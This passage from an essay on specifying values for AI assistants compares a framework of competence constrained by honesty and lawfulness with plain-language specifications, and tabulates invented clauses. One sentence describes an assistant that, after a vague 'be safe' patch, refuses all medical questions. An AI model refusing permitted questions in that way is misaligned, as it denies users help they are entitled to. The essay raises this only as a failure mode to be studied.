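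Competence is the objective, and the other three are constraints on how the system may pursue it. If no answer satisfies all three, the system declines. Kazeev and Phan's structure rules out lies told for a person's own good, however much good they do. A system graded only on results would learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to take it. A needs-based system trying to get Ben to take his antibiotics would need the same rule against lying.

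They supply the aspirations in two ways. The first is what people say they want, such as an honest assistant. This is still a preference, but people express it on reflection instead of in the middle of a conversation, so it resembles Gabriel's informed preferences. It works fairly well for the assistant's conduct, because people who enjoy flattery may still not want an adviser that flatters them. It is less useful for deciding how someone should live, because the woman who eats last might reflect for a long time and still aspire to be a devoted daughter-in-law.

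The second source is how societies fare. Kazeev and Phan argue that people's values often contribute to failed states, extreme inequality and declining happiness, and that AI shouldn't pass such values on. This standard judges values by their outcomes, and it seems to include basic needs without listing them, since much of what makes a failed state bad is that its people are hungry or unsafe. It is also hard to apply to a single custom, because showing which values caused a state to fail is much harder than showing that a woman is underweight.

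The floor protects needs only indirectly. Kazeev and Phan want to grade advice by its results, such as clinical outcomes or repaired relationships, but the user's goal determines which result counts. If the bride wants to lose eight kilograms, a diet that achieves this scores well. Honesty would require the assistant to tell her the risks, but none of the four commitments makes her health an objective.

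Kazeev and Phan defend lawfulness as a commitment to predictable rules that apply to everyone, so an assistant shouldn't help with bribes even where bribery is normal. But courts could apply a law with perfect consistency even if it recognised only a husband's signature. Kazeev and Phan accept that some statutes are unjust, and an assistant would need a standard beyond lawfulness to recognise them.

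### What written specifications leave to the model

Developers mostly put norms into a specification by writing them down. Edelman and colleagues classify Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written guidelines for its models, as "values-as-text", meaning principles in ordinary language that a language model has to interpret.

They illustrate the difficulty with a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to be helpful could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts, and all three would fit the instruction. Patching the text can cause new problems. Adding "but be safe" after an accident, for example, might lead the assistant to refuse all medical questions. Members of the public who helped write one set of principles contributed "The AI should be fun", which gives even less guidance.

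These examples show how a text can fail, but not how often models misapply one. Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question how consistently language models apply values in different contexts. Leibo and colleagues are more optimistic about plain language. Researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. A robot run by a language model can already distinguish the two, and its owner can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. This instruction works because the model has learned janitors' norms from its training text, but it also brings in all of those norms, including any the owner would have left out.

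Clauses differ in how much they leave to the model. These invented ones cover subjects that any specification for a general assistant has to address:

| Invented clause | What it states | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Don't help a user eat so little that she becomes ill | A need | Medical facts |
| Discourage users from relying on the assistant for decisions | A norm of self-reliance | How much reliance is too much |
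| Don't lecture adults about their choices | A norm of respect | What counts as a lecture |
| Care about the user's long-term well-being | Neither, since it defers to a shared understanding | Most of what makes a life go well |
| Follow local custom | Whatever norms are in force | Which customs, and whose version of them |

The first clause settles the bride's request for a crash diet if the diet would make her ill. The third might stop the assistant from explaining why it declined. The fourth sounds closest to a standard based on needs, but it could support either granting or refusing the request, depending on whether the model has learned that a bride's happiness on her wedding day matters more than three weeks of hunger.

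The last clause would encode every local norm, good or bad. A developer could change it to "take local custom into account when working out what would help", which conditions on the norms instead. A meal planner would serve the woman last under either wording, but the new one would also require it to make sure that four rotis were left for her.
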